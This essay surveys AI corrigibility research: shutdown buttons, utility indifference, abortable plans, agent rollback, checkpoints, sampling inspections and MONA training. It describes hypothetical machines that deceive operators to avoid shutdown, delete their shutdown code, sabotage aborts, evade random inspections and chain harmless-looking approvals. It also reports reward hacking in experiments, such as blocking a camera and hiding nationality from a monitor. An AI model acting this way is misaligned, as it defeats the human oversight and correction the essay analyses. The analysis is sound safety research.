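Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, measure how much people give up by insisting on obedience. In their model, a person who knows her own preferences gives a robot one order each round, sometimes a poor one. The robot works out her preferences from her orders, then decides whether to follow the latest one. The researchers prove that always obeying is optimal if and only if she never gives a poor order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes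 disobeying. The worse her orders are, the greater its eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences.

As the robot learns, it comes to follow its operator's orders only when they match the best action anyway. It still serves her well, but her orders no longer change what it does, so it has stopped deferring to her in any useful sense.

All this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose model left out some of what the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that blindly followed every order. Robots whose model added irrelevant considerations obeyed too often but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

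Suppose the factory machine's model of its operator includes only cost, speed and purity. She orders it to stop using a certain gas because she worries about the ozone layer. If the order makes the factory slower, more expensive and less pure, no weighting of the three can explain it, so the machine treats the order as a mistake, even though it was the only evidence that could have corrected the machine's model of what she cares about.

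Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. If a robot estimates preferences in one standard way and its model is adequate, it should nearly always obey a person's first order. A robot that is about to refuse that order can therefore infer that its model is missing something, and obey. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This advice is sensible when the model is missing some of the person's preferences, but it doesn't help when an operator gives a harmful order because she doesn't understand the plan.

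### Stopping whoever presses the button

Builders could instead try to make a machine that stops when told, however poor the operator's judgement. Soares and colleagues looked for a goal with this property. They wanted a machine that:

- shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button
- has no incentive to prevent the press
- has no incentive to cause the press
- builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too
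- otherwise does its normal job.

Nothing on this list requires the person at the button to have a good reason.

The simplest attempt gives the machine its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. To see how this fails, suppose that the normal score for finishing the factory is 10 and that the operators will press the button with probability 0.3. The machine can deceive them, which lowers its normal score to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1. Its expected score is 7 + 0.3*c* if it leaves them alone and 8.1 + 0.1*c* if it deceives them, so deception scores higher if *c* is below 5.5. The machine might instead frighten the operators, which also lowers its normal score to 9 but raises the probability to 0.8. Its expected score is then 1.8 + 0.8*c*, which is higher than for leaving them alone if *c* is above 10.4.

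Soares and colleagues prove in general that a machine scores higher by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button if the score for shutdown is low enough, and by provoking them to press it if that score is high enough. The second failure may be more alarming, because the surest way to make people press the button could be to do something terrible. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything special about shutdown.

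At *c* = 10, neither trick benefits the machine. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference is meant to achieve this balance in general, by adding compensation to the machine's score when someone presses the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the compensation as the best score the machine could expect from its normal job minus the best it could expect from shutting down. If finishing is worth 10 and a clean shutdown is worth 6, the compensation is 4, and the machine expects 10 either way. It then has nothing to gain by influencing the operators, even if they decide by coin toss whether to press the button.

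But the compensation grows when the shutdown goes badly. Suppose the machine deletes its own shutdown code, so that pressing the button leads to an outcome worth 0. The compensation rises from 4 to 10, so the machine's expected total is still 10. The machine is therefore indifferent to what happens after a press, and if it can rewrite itself, it has no reason to keep the code that makes the button work.

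In another version, the machine plans as if there were, say, a 25 percent chance that someone will press the button, whatever the machine does. This can lead to strange plans. In Arbital's example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, so the machine takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Because it treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent, it plans as if it had reduced the chance of an impact to 25 percent too.

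Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a version called causal indifference, in which the machine plans both for the shutdown button being pressed and for it not being pressed, but treats both as events it can't influence. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, found that this improves on Armstrong's version, because the machine prepares for shutdown and avoids building helpers that would ignore a shutdown. Indifference removes the machine's reason to mislead the operator, but it doesn't give the machine an incentive to keep her properly informed, which is a serious gap when she can't read the plan.

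### Is corrigibility unnatural?

In the essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that these failures have a common cause. He calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", meaning reasoning that chooses actions for their results. A machine that is good at reaching goals in general has learned to notice obstacles and get around them, and an operator who might switch it off is an obstacle to almost any goal. He compares training such a machine to be corrigible to training a system that has learned arithmetic to make one exception and say that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold in the cases the system was trained on, but it will probably break on very different problems. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down.

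One small organisation's failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. The comparison with arithmetic is also only partly convincing. If 222 + 222 were 555, other sums would have to be wrong too, but a preference for stopping when told doesn't contradict any fact about the world and conflicts only with a goal that stopping would frustrate. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against a machine with an ordinary goal and an exception for the shutdown button, which is roughly what utility indifference tries to build.

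The robot in the off-switch game needs no such exception, because deferring helps it achieve its goal. But it defers only while the operator's judgement is good enough to be useful, so people who can't judge the machine's plan can't rely on this kind of deference. Nobody has found a satisfactory formula for deference that doesn't depend on the operator's competence.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, avoid the conflict by making shutdown the machine's goal. Such a machine has no reason to resist being shut down, and if it gets access to its own off switch, it will press it. If it becomes able to escape human control, it will shut down and do no harm, which also warns its operators that it has reached a dangerous level of ability. Others would make corrigibility the machine's only goal, so that it has no ordinary goal that could conflict with corrigibility.

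A shutdown-seeking machine has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button, as Soares and colleagues warned. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is less serious than it looks. It may be manageable if operators can see whether the machine has earned its shutdown. Suppose the operators keep the button out of its reach and promise to press it once the factory is finished. The machine then needs them to *believe* that the factory is finished and works as they wanted. If they can't judge the factory, a convincing imitation would work just as well and might be much easier to build.

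### When obedience protects anyone

A machine that always obeys can do only as much good as its orders allow. Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together ensure people are no worse off for having a machine they can switch off. They measure results on a scale where 0 is neutral.

- The machine is obedient if it really shuts down whenever the operator asks, along with any helpers it has built.
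- The operator is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the machine continue is worse on average than stopping it.
- The machine is cautious if shutting it down is worth at least 0 on average.

The proof has two cases. When the operator asks for shutdown, the obedient machine stops. When she doesn't, continuing is on average at least as good as stopping, because she is vigilant. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution keeps the value of always stopping at 0 or above.

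If the operator isn't vigilant, the machine's obedience doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose half of the machine's steps are worth +1 and half −5, and the operator approves them all. The machine never disobeys, but its steps are worth −2 on average.

Vigilance doesn't require her to understand the plan, however, because the definition refers only to the information she has. If nine steps in ten are good and she can't tell which, going ahead is worth 0.4 on average and stopping is worth 0, so she is vigilant if she lets every step through, even though one in ten will be harmful. If half of the steps are bad, she is vigilant only if she stops them all, and then she will never get a factory. She can therefore be vigilant without knowing what a particular step does, but she has to know roughly how often steps of this kind do harm. That is hard to learn about a machine doing something for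 the first time, especially if the machine chooses which steps to show her.

Carey and Everitt therefore ask the machine to ensure that the operator is vigilant, which rules out deceiving her or withholding information to avoid shutdown. They don't claim that this prevents all manipulation. A machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant operator might rightly let it continue because the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm.

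Carey and Everitt also give a reason to want obedience from a machine that knows better than its operator. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then shuts down exactly when it should, even though this means ignoring the user's request. The outcome is good if the chatbot has understood the user correctly. But if the user comes to care about being obeyed, the chatbot will carry on as before. Carey and Everitt prove that, provided people remain vigilant, a machine leaves them in control through changes of mind like this only if it is obedient and ensures their vigilance.

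They propose building a machine that does its job as well as it can while meeting all three conditions, but they acknowledge a circularity. Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for people, so a machine could apply the definitions directly only if its builders had already written down what is good for people. If they had, they could tell the machine to pursue it and would have much less need to correct it. In practice, builders would have to settle for approximations.

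A machine without caution can defeat the off switch without ever disobeying, by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has taken over running an electricity network, so that letting it continue is worth −5 but cutting it off abruptly is worth −20. A vigilant operator will leave it running. The machine has obeyed every order and she has chosen correctly, but people are still worse off than if nobody had switched it on.

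## Can a half-finished task be stopped without harm?

A shutdown button stops a machine, but it does not by itself safely end what the machine has started. If an operator shuts off the machine running an electricity network, someone still has to run the network. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a machine ordered to paint a car pink, which starts by building nanomachines that copy themselves and apply the paint. If someone presses the shutdown button, the machine takes no further action, but the nanomachines it has already made may keep going.

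Yudkowsky would add an abort button. The machine then has to build the nanomachines so that all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves whenever the abort order comes. The machine itself should have as little as possible left to do. A plan is abortable if the part already carried out and the abort *together* have minimal impact on the world, whenever the order comes. Let *W* be the world as it would have been without the project, and *A*(*t*) the world that results from following the plan until time *t* and then aborting. The condition is

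difference between *A*(*t*) and *W* ≤ ε, for every *t* from start to finish,

where ε is a small amount of change that the operators will accept. Measuring the difference is a hard problem in itself. The words "for every *t*" make the condition strict, because operators don't get to choose the day on which they discover a reason to stop.

Shutdown has to be even more reliable when the task involves things that copy themselves. Suppose there are a billion nanomachines and the self-destruct fails in one out of every million. A thousand survive, and if they double every hour, there will be a billion again in about 20 hours.

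The machine may have a part in the abort, so operators should order the abort before they switch the machine off. But they are most likely to want an abort when they have stopped trusting the machine, so an abort that people can start without it would be safer. Even a shutdown-seeking machine could leave something running. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that it might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds.

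### What today's agents leave behind

The same gap exists for today's AI agents, which are mostly language models that act through tools such as email and databases. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) lists six places where people can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of these places does not stop everything. If someone stops the model, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If someone cuts off one tool, the agent's program may use another. Nor can a halt at any of the six recall a sent message or reverse a payment, which Perez calls "the blind spot of stop".

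Rollback, or restoring an earlier state, is supposed to deal with what a halted task leaves behind. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that people can always roll back an agent's own state by deleting the later part of the text it works from, but can only partly undo changes to the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the agent and its working environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can try something else. The system is useful for software work, but can only restore an environment that someone has saved.

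Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Deleting a public message fails the third requirement, because readers may remember it. Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the procedure didn't attempt a merge when the edits overlapped. An exact undo of a long project could therefore destroy months of work that people had built on its results.

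A restored agent may also repeat an action. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it may send a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, and the server may treat this as new. The agent could pay a supplier twice, for instance. There is little evidence on how often recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

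Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that kill switches work only if people can specify the triggering events in advance, and that rollbacks need a clearly defined safe state to return to. The objection to kill switches is weaker when a person controls the switch, because she can react to events nobody listed. The objection to rollbacks is harder to answer. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", but, as Perez notes, it doesn't settle what counts as one.

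### Where the factory can turn back

For the molecular factory, what counts as a safe state changes as the work proceeds. The twelve stages might run like this:

| Stages | What the machine does | Breaking off |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Designs the factory on an isolated computer | Free, apart from the lost work |
| 4–5 | Buys chemicals and equipment | Costly: operators can return the goods, but suppliers have seen the orders |
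| 6–8 | Makes the parts and assembles them with the power off | Costly: operators have to dismantle everything and dispose of it |
| 9 | Runs the first reaction | Costly before or after the reaction, possibly impossible in the middle |
| 10 | Has the factory build copies of its own equipment | Costly if the abort reaches every copy, otherwise impossible |
| 11 | Sends medicine to patients | Impossible for doses that patients have taken |
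| 12 | Runs at full output while other manufacturers close their plants | Impossible without leaving patients short of medicine |

A point of no return is a step after which stopping the task no longer restores an acceptable state. Its position depends partly on what the operators will accept. If they can accept losing money but cannot accept even one copy of the equipment surviving, it comes at stage ten, unless the abort at that stage works perfectly. If the design has to stay secret, it may come at stage four, when suppliers see the orders.

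Stage nine is different because stopping safely is only temporarily impossible. Perez explains that a running chemical plant holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Similarly, a passenger alarm on a modern train applies the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

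The best response to a stop order may be to carry on briefly until the task reaches a safe stopping place. This is risky with a machine whose work people can't judge, because it can always claim that the next safe place is a little further on. Operators could reduce the risk by setting the stopping places, and a time limit for reaching one, before work begins.

### Harmless steps first

Operators can also postpone the point of no return by having the machine do whatever is easy to undo first. Suppose that something is wrong with the factory project, that each stage takes a month, and that the operators have an independent 5 percent chance of discovering the problem in any month. If copying begins at stage ten, they have nine months in which to discover it, and their chance of doing so in time is

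1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 0.37.

A machine planning for speed might start copying equipment in month four, because more equipment would speed up the remaining work. It might finish in seven months instead of twelve, but the operators' chance of finding the problem before copying begins would fall to about 14 percent.

If the order of steps is fixed, operators can also check whether the machine is following it without understanding the design. If they find equipment copying itself in month four, they know the machine has departed from the agreed order, which is reason enough to stop it.

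Deciding which steps are harmless is difficult. An operator who can't judge the plan may not know what a chemical is for, but she can often tell whether work takes place on an isolated computer, in a sealed building or out in the world. Sorting steps by location is crude, but it requires much less knowledge than sorting them by purpose. In some plans, the harmless steps can't all come first. If the machine can finish the design only after seeing how patients respond to the medicine, an irreversible step has to come early.

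### An abort that nobody can judge

If the AI also designs the procedure for aborting the task, the operators may be unable to judge that procedure either. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an agent's action and shows people the steps before they approve the action. With other systems, people can audit the rollback only after it has happened. Showing the steps first is clearly better when an agent changes files or permissions, because people can check them. For the factory, the recovery steps might be as hard to understand as the plan.

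But an abort can be much simpler than the plan it ends. People who don't understand any part of the factory may still know that a hot enough furnace will destroy every part. Operators could reject any plan that can't be aborted by familiar means like this. That would exclude plans that release anything from the building, and most plans powerful enough for a pivotal act may do so.

Testing an unfamiliar abort mechanism provides limited reassurance because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose operators try the self-destruct on a thousand nanomachines in a sealed chamber. If it fails in one out of every million, they have a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no failures, but about a thousand machines would survive if a billion were used in the real project. A test large enough to reveal the flaw would be nearly as dangerous as the project.

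Real conditions can also differ from test conditions in ways nobody thought to try. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way of undoing a saved change in Git, a program that programmers use to track versions of files, failed to restore everything when the user had been in the middle of merging two versions. People should expect more such surprises from an abort that a superhuman machine designed than from Git, which people wrote and know very well.

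Someone can also sabotage an abort without anyone noticing. Perez recounts how investigators in 2017 found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant, written to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI could similarly sabotage an abort so that its work survives, and the abort might still pass every drill.

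### When stopping is worse than finishing

Some tasks are dangerous to leave half done, even if the abort itself works. For example, if operators stop a machine halfway through disabling the hardware on which hostile groups could build a dangerous AI, those groups will be alarmed and still partly equipped.

Suppose finishing this defence is worth +10, a disaster caused by the machine is worth −100, and never starting is worth 0. If the chance of disaster is *p*, starting is worth 10 − 110*p*, so an operator should refuse to start if *p* is above about 9 percent. If stopping halfway is worth −20, and the values of finishing and of disaster haven't changed by then, she should let the machine continue unless *p* is above about 27 percent. So if she finds evidence at the halfway point that *p* is 20 percent, she should let the machine continue, even though she would have been right to refuse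 to start at that risk.

She should therefore consider the harm of stopping partway before she approves the plan, while she can still refuse without loss. A version of the defence that could be stopped safely would remove the −20, but stopping it would still leave people facing the danger that made them want the defence.

Harm can also continue after an AI is stopped. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the plants that make most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. Conitzer worries about a slower version, in which people come to depend on a powerful AI, perhaps for their survival, before it shuts itself down.

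### What silence should mean

Operators can set the machine to continue by default until someone objects, or to stop by default whenever it doesn't receive fresh permission. The two defaults lead to different behavior when the operators are silent, whether they are confused, asleep or cut off from the machine.

Engineers have often treated a missing signal as a sign of danger. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required drivers who heard a warning charge explode on the rail to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. In many process plants, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process towards its safe state.

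This rule would help a great deal with the nanomachines. If each one needed a new signal every hour to go on copying itself, one with a broken receiver would stop, whereas under the other rule it would be among the thousand that survive the abort. The rule also helps when people don't understand what they are seeing. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators misread several alarms as a familiar problem, and a toxic release killed four workers. A process that halts without fresh permission doesn't depend on anyone interpreting an alarm correctly, although it gives little protection if operators grant permission out of habit.

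Stopping by default is safe only if the stopped state stays safe without anyone maintaining it. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train full of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it off, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

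For the factory, this favours stopping by default through stage eight, when a stopped project simply stays idle. At stage nine, the machine should need permission to start the reaction, and should then continue to the next safe stopping place even if it receives no further signal. By stage twelve, continuing by default may be better for patients, as long as people can still order a gradual shutdown. A defensive system is the hardest case, because stopping by default would let an enemy disable it by blocking the operators' signal.

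## What can a checkpoint during the work reveal?

If the machine needs permission to start the first reaction at stage nine, somebody has to decide whether to give it. A checkpoint is a point in the work that the machine may not pass until it meets a stated condition or an operator approves. Operators who don't understand the design can still learn something at a checkpoint, but what they learn depends on what they look at:

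- They can read the next step the machine proposes, and approve or refuse it.
- They can compare the latest results with predictions the machine registered earlier.
- They can pick out some of the artifacts and inspect them.

### Approving the next step

An operator can refuse a step that exceeds the budget, departs from the agreed order or breaks another rule, even if she doesn't know what the step is for. She can also hold back any step that would make the project impossible to reverse. But she learns very little from a step that breaks no rule. If the AI asks for a second furnace at stage six, she can check the price and the wiring, but both may be fine whatever the furnace is for.

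Software developers have a lot of practice with this kind of checkpoint. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. We can't conclude much from that figure alone, because most commands are routine and should be approved.

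A more informative experiment involved 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 13.6 percent refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

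Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and people may be more careful at work. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands late in a session, they would still miss about 85 percent of them.

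The commands were easy to recognise, so the testers missed them mainly through inattention. Operators of the factory project would also miss things through inattention, and they would lack the knowledge to recognise some dangers.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Many of those users probably just wanted something different, but the figure suggests that people read a plan more closely than the fiftieth approval request. This is a reason to use a few checkpoints between stages rather than thousands of small ones, although each approval then covers more work and the operator can miss more.

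People also remove checkpoints that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Operators could test their own attention by planting dangerous requests, as in the experiment. If they catch only five in a hundred, their approval means little. A high catch rate would be less conclusive, because they can plant only dangers that somebody already knows about.

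### Predictions made in advance

Before each stage, operators could have the machine predict their instrument readings, such as the temperature, the electricity used and the weight of the waste. They would store the predictions where the machine can't alter them and compare them with the results. If the machine predicted 100 kilograms of waste and produced 140, operators could see the difference without understanding the reaction.

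The predictions have to be specific enough that they could turn out wrong, and the operators should choose what the machine predicts. If a competent machine makes 200 such predictions and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong through bad luck, about ten will be wrong. So operators need to decide beforehand how many wrong predictions, or how large an error, will stop the work.

If the AI's prediction for a stage is far off, the AI probably either doesn't understand what it is doing or is doing something it didn't mention. For example, if stage six uses 40 percent more electricity than the AI predicted, something in the building is drawing the extra power, and the operators can look for it.

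A match shows that the machine is competent but leaves its intentions open. Suppose operators start with the beliefs in the first column below. A competent machine makes a correct prediction 95 percent of the time, whatever its goal, and an incompetent one does so 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, their beliefs should change like this:

| The machine is | Before | After a match | After a miss |
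|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, with the intended goal | 60% | 84% | 9% |
| Competent, with another goal | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| Incompetent | 30% | 2% | 89% |

The match has made it more likely that the machine is competent but has the wrong goal. Competence with the intended goal is still six times as likely, and a hundred more matches of this kind wouldn't change that ratio.

Predictions help operators tell a trustworthy machine from one with another goal only if the second machine would have to predict something different. Suppose it secretly needs extra power. If it leaves the extra power out of its prediction, the prediction will be wrong. If it includes the power, the prediction will be right, and the operators may ask why the stage needs so much. But, as with the genie's forecasts, a machine that plans to behave well until stage ten will have the same record up to then as a trustworthy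 one.

The choice of measurements also limits what a match between prediction and result can show. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 500 small changes to software. Each changed behavior that the program's documentation promised, yet the program passed its existing tests before and after. In one illustration, a program that should give credit only for exactly matching answers gives credit for answers with a similar meaning. A prediction that the tests would pass would have been right all 500 times. The researchers made these changes deliberately, so the test set shows that such changes are possible, but not how often agents make them.

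### Inspecting a sample

Suppose inspectors draw 500 of the factory's 10,000 parts at random. Their chance of finding something wrong depends on how many parts are faulty and on how often they recognise a fault in front of them:

| | Inspectors recognise every fault | Inspectors recognise one fault in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of parts are faulty, spread at random | 99.3% | 63% |
| One part is faulty | 5% | 1% |

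The top row comes from the formula for random inspections, with *n* = 500 and *d* = 1 or 0.2. In the bottom row, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including the faulty part. Even when it does, inspectors who recognise one fault in five will usually pass the part.

Random sampling is a good check on careless work, because a machine that makes ordinary mistakes will probably make many of them. But it is a poor check on sabotage. A machine that sabotages one part has to hide only that part, and inspectors would need to examine 9,500 parts to have a 95 percent chance of even looking at it.

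Sampling is much more likely to expose a harmful scheme if the scheme needs more faulty parts. With 20 faulty parts, inspectors who recognise every fault in their sample have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. A machine that knows about the inspections therefore has reason to choose a scheme that depends on very few faulty parts.

The machine also mustn't be able to predict the sample. If it can work out which 500 parts the inspectors will take, it can put the fault in one of the other 9,500, and the chance of finding it falls from 5 percent to zero. Operators should draw the sample only after the machine has finished the parts and can no longer change them.

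A clean sample limits how many faults there are likely to be. If inspectors who recognise every fault find none in a sample of 500 parts, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 60 of the 10,000 parts are faulty. If they recognise only one fault in five, that limit rises to about 300. In either case, they learn little about whether there is even one faulty part.

More inspectors help if their mistakes are independent. Five inspectors who each recognise a fifth of faults would then together recognise about 67 percent. But if one misses a fault because it depends on physics that nobody knows, the other four will miss it too.

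Operators could also inspect the most dangerous parts first. If only 1,000 parts touch reactive chemicals and the faulty part is among them, inspecting 500 of these raises the chance of inspecting the faulty one from 5 to 50 percent. This requires knowing where danger can arise, which operators may know for explosions but not for a kind of harm they have never heard of.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable plan

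Steps can pass every checkpoint and still add up to something the operators would have refused. The simplest way is for small risks to accumulate. Suppose operators approve any step with no more than a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. If the machine takes a hundred such steps and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Operators can deal with this by setting a risk limit for the whole project and subtracting each step's risk from what remains. That requires them to estimate the risk of each step, which is difficult when they don't know what the step does.

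Sampling also rarely catches a harmful combination of harmless parts. The 10,000 parts form almost 50 million pairs. If the danger lies in one pair, a random sample of 500 parts has a 0.25 percent chance of including both, and inspectors would still have to test the two together. Dangerous sets of three or more parts would be even harder to find.

Approvals can combine in the same way. Suppose the machine asks in March for access to a storeroom, so that deliveries don't have to wait for staff. In May it asks to move a camera that is in the way of a pipe. In July it asks to run at night, when electricity is cheap. Each request has a sensible reason, and the operator grants all three. The machine can now enter an unwatched storeroom at night, which she would probably have refused if it had asked in March.

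She would have a better chance of noticing if each checkpoint also covered what the machine has become *able* to do since the work began. She could keep a list of the places it can enter, the equipment it controls and the things nobody is watching. Keeping this list requires much less engineering knowledge than judging the design. It will still omit abilities she can't recognise, such as making something dangerous from three ordinary chemicals.

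### A separate machine for each stage

Operators could make such combinations less likely by ensuring that nothing plans across the whole project. Yudkowsky's design principles for a limited machine include myopia. Where the task allows it, a separate instance carries out each stage and considers nothing beyond that stage's results. The stages connect through a short description of the state in which each instance must leave the work.

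In the factory, one instance would receive an instruction at stage four to buy equipment that meets a given description, and its job would end there. It would have no reason to buy a chemical for a hidden purpose at stage nine, because it would gain nothing from that stage.

If operators can't design the factory, they may not be able to describe what each stage has to hand over. A machine could write all twelve descriptions instead, but it would have to think about the whole project. An instance could also leave behind something its description doesn't mention. And if the instances are copies of one model, the copy at stage four may be able to guess what the copy at stage nine would do with an unusual chemical. They may still be able to cooperate even though separating them removes their reward for it.

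Short-sighted workers can also cause long-term harm without meaning to. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a separate component that checks whether the solution to a one-day task will have effects over the next year. It outputs yes or no, and a "yes" warns the operators. The component that looks for solutions never learns from these outputs, because otherwise it would search for solutions that get a "no", including harmful ones that the check misses. Operators also have to avoid requesting new solutions until one passes, since that is the same search done by hand.

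### Training a machine not to plan past its overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to train an AI system to be short-sighted. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers wouldn't want and that includes at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone.

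In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to the most reward over a whole task. For each action, it maximises

reward for this step + expected reward from all later steps.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's estimate, made before she sees the outcome, of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to take actions that help much later, but only if she can see beforehand why they would.

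The Camera Dropbox test shows the difference. A simulated agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole, and it should push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the task when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

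Suppose that blocking the camera takes ten extra moves, each with a penalty of 0.01. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to block the camera because the extra point it gains later outweighs the total penalty of 0.1. Under MONA, the later point doesn't count towards the moves that made it possible. Each move earns approval only if the overseer sees a use for it, and she sees no good reason to put a box in front of the camera.

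As expected, the agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data the original team released for a neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. After MONA, it cheated 0.0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. In these tests, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly, so the results show that the training rule works with an excellent overseer but are weaker evidence about a mediocre one. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent behaved as intended less consistently, but they could still get good performance without cheating by letting the agent look somewhat further ahead.

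The other two experiments used language models on tasks with two steps. In one, a model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Operators who can't judge a product directly should worry about this kind of result, where the worse system gets the higher measured reward.

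In the other, a model handled invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality of one applicant, from Welsh to English, the rewritten text described the same finances more harshly. A person approving that text at a checkpoint would have seen a slightly stern summary. After training with MONA, the model did about as well as the permitted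 information allowed, and changing the nationality had no effect on its performance.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

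### What MONA gives up

MONA depends on the overseer judging each step by whether it looks useful, never by whether it worked. To test what happens when approval depends on results, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. At checkpoints that compare results with predictions, operators can safely use the comparison to decide whether to stop, but also training the machine on it brings back the reward for strategies they don't understand.

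The system becomes safer but loses good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that move would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce with MONA, because nobody would have approved of it. Similarly, an overseer in the thirteenth century would have seen no point in an air conditioner's pump and pipes.

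They still think that systems trained with MONA could become strongly superhuman, because an overseer can recognise a good step that she would never have thought of, and many such steps can add up to a large advance. They also prove that if the approval for each step equals the result an expert could expect after taking it, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. So whether MONA could produce the factory depends on whether steps that each make sense to a person can lead to 10,000 parts that no person could have designed. Much of engineering has progressed in roughly this way, but a plan that relies on undiscovered physics probably couldn't be reached this way.

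Even if MONA performs well enough, it does nothing about a harmful single step that looks good, and the system still gains by misleading its overseer about the step she is judging. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman machine. MONA also removes only the incentive that training gives for multi-step cheating, so a system could still pursue a long-term goal it acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose bad behaviour developers can usually still detect and fix.

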